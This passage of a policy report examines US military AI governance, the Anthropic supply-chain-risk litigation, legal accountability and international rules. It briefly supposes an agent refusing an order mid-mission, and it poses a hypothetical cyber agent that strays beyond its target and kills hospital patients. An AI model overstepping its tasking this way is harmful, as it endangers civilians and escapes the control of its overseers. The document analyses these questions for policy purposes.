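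The board cannot waive the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the DoD 180 days to write a policy on the security and governance of AI, including protection against prompt injection. Section 1513 requires a security framework that builds on the DoD's existing cybersecurity rules. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models against common standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. These sections apply to AI in general, so they cover supply and cyber agents. But Congress mostly told the DoD to write the rules itself, so their strength depends on DoD officials.

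Courtney, a US Navy officer, also finds that each service decides for itself how much test evidence is enough. If the Air Force certifies a maintenance model, the Navy does not even have to read the results. The same agent could therefore pass in one service and fail in another.

The software instruction in force since 8 September has the clearest rule on who answers for an AI system's work. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and they must treat it as unverified input, according to MeriTalk. They must also record which models and versions they used. For proprietary software, they may use only formally approved AI tools that meet the DoD's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. No equally clear rule covers a supply officer whose agent places orders, though it would be sensible to call those orders unverified input too.

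### The congressional auditor's review

The Government Accountability Office's review of ten of the DoD's more than 300 AI projects, published on 14 October, also looked at how the department oversees those ten. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, summarises the main findings. The auditors surveyed one official from each of the ten projects about six "responsible AI" tenets that the DoD adopted in 2021, which include continuous monitoring.

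Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage, when a team may not have planned its monitoring yet.

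The tenets are also weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as a memo rather than a department instruction. The office that helps teach staff about them had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The DoD agreed to address the understaffing and to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI, but had done neither by 22 October.

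### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and robots. Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Project Agincourt, the team planning the command, aims to nominate its commander by 7 January and have it working by 1 October 2027.

The command would influence which unmanned systems the services buy, how they test them and what careers they offer their operators. Regional commanders would get more freedom to choose their mix of systems. The project's leaders want competitions, exercises and combat results to determine which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

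Accounts differ on how much Congress must approve. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new command by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm a four-star commander and that special budget powers may need legislation. The two accounts are compatible if the president creates the command and Congress gives it most of its powers.

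Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains a similar plan. It would authorise a command with its own budget and the power to run operational tests. That could speed up testing, but the organisation responsible for expanding the use of these systems would also judge whether they are ready.

None of these plans mentions agents that do office work or defend networks. They do cover logistics, because the Army wants autonomous resupply boats by fiscal 2028. If the boats are unarmed, the new command will have influence over them, but Directive 3000.09 will not apply to them.

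### May a supplier restrict lawful military use?

The DoD wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Hegseth announced on 27 February that the DoD would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for vulnerabilities to threats such as spying or sabotage. The DoD cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

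*What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) reports that the DoD opposed letting a private company define the purposes for which the armed forces may use AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty in operations. He has a point, since a commander loses some control over an agent that refuses an order mid-mission, whatever the supplier's reasons.

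Anthropic argued that some uses are too harmful to support under any contract, and that the DoD was punishing it for its views. Seventeen former national security officials backed the company in a brief to the appeals court. They warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the DoD dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also objected that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination.

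The DoD had relied on two statutes, so the cases went to two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation unlawful. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and could not give a reason to expect sabotage.

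On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the DoD reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the DoD considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

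The DoD can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. This ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

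Neither court held that a supplier must sell its model for every lawful use. The dispute is over restrictions that stay in the product after the sale. A commander can plan around a restriction fixed in the contract much more easily than one the supplier may change later. The majority feared that the supplier might make such changes.

Trump's June memorandum requires contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems after delivery without federal approval, Small Wars Journal reports. It does not settle what a supplier may train into a model before delivery. The memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), so a supplier that insists on its own limits may still lose the business.

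The case for letting elected governments and the law set the limits is stronger where detailed law exists. For cyber and supply agents, a requirement to act lawfully currently leaves much undecided. If suppliers may not set tighter limits, Congress, the DoD or the commander will have to.

### Who answers under the law of armed conflict?

In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a cyber agent to disable an enemy's air defence network. The agent also shuts down a power controller that the network shares with a hospital, and patients die. The commander has seen good test results, and the operator is watching 50 agents at once. The developer has removed the model's cyber filters at the armed forces' request.

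| Who | When they answer for it | This case |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its forces broke a rule of international law | Responsible if planners failed to take feasible precautions to protect civilians |
| Commander | He committed a crime, or failed to prevent or punish one by his subordinates | Criminal only if his own decision was seriously at fault |
| Operator | He usually acted with intent or knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | Missing one alert among many is probably not a war crime |
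| Developer | It knowingly helped with a crime, or is liable for a defective product | Criminal liability is unlikely |

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under international law, it is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, so it could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming its own software. But if planners took every feasible precaution and people were still killed by accident, the state may not have broken any rule.

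The law on commanders fits agents less well. A commander can be guilty of his soldiers' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did nothing. This rule requires a soldier to have committed a crime, which an agent cannot do. So prosecutors would have to prove that the commander himself was at fault, for example that he launched the agent knowing it tended to stray into civilian systems.

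In American courts, a contractor that built equipment to the government's precise specifications, and warned of dangers the government did not know about, usually has a defence against claims over the design. If the DoD asked a developer to remove the filters, it would be difficult to sue the developer for doing so.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons in war if neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly be blamed and punishing the machine is pointless. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) also asks who is responsible when an agent makes a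 mistake or escalates a conflict.

One reply is that a person still chose to deploy the agent, and someone who uses a tool he cannot predict takes responsibility for the risk. This is convincing when the commander knew how often the agent fails, but less so when headquarters supplied it without publishing error rates, as seems to be common. Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that responsibility can be divided among everyone who shaped the decision, including the senior officers who set the conditions of use. That describes the hospital case better, but if each person's share is small, nobody may face punishment. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should compensate victims of serious harm from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would not necessarily give any individual a stronger reason to take care.

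Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. An officer with six seconds for each approval is clearly at risk of this, because his name is in the log, while the people who decided how many agents he would supervise may not be.

Most mistakes by supply agents will never raise questions about war crimes. Ordinary military discipline covers negligence as well as intent, so the accountability gap is smaller for these mistakes. The US Army can make soldiers pay for property lost through their negligence, usually up to a month's basic pay. An officer who approved the delivery of 16 alternators to Northfield without reading the address might face an inquiry into whether he should pay. He could reasonably reply that nobody had given him a list of the brigade's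 addresses to check against.

### Rules outside the United States

Several countries' rules and declarations on military AI cover agents that are not weapons, but the ones with the widest international support are not binding.

| Rules | Do they cover agents that are not weapons? | Are they binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Within the Ministry of Defence |
| NATO: principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | No, a political commitment |
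| China: position papers for the UN | Only in general terms | No |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | No treaty in force |

Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including logistics and office work. It requires the main parts of the Ministry of Defence to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. For weapons, British policy is to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in choosing and attacking targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American wording.

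NATO's six principles include accountability and "governability", which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The principles apply to any military use of AI, but each ally decides how to carry them out.

China has published its views on military AI, but little about the internal rules its forces follow. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described an autonomous weapon as unacceptable if it is lethal, works without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and develops in ways people did not expect. A weapon must have all five features, so the definition would cover almost no real system. It would not cover an agent that orders parts, because that agent is not lethal.

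The UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and Project Ploughshares considers that the talks have struggled to produce concrete results. Some countries want to move the discussion to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, but several major states insist that the convention is the right place for it.

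In December 2024, the General Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The US-led declaration of 2023 is more specific, extending to decision support, finance and personnel systems, though Project Ploughshares doubts that the Trump administration will continue to support it. If British and American units shared a depot today, JSP 936 would apply to the British ordering agent, but no equivalent departmental directive on autonomy would cover the American one.
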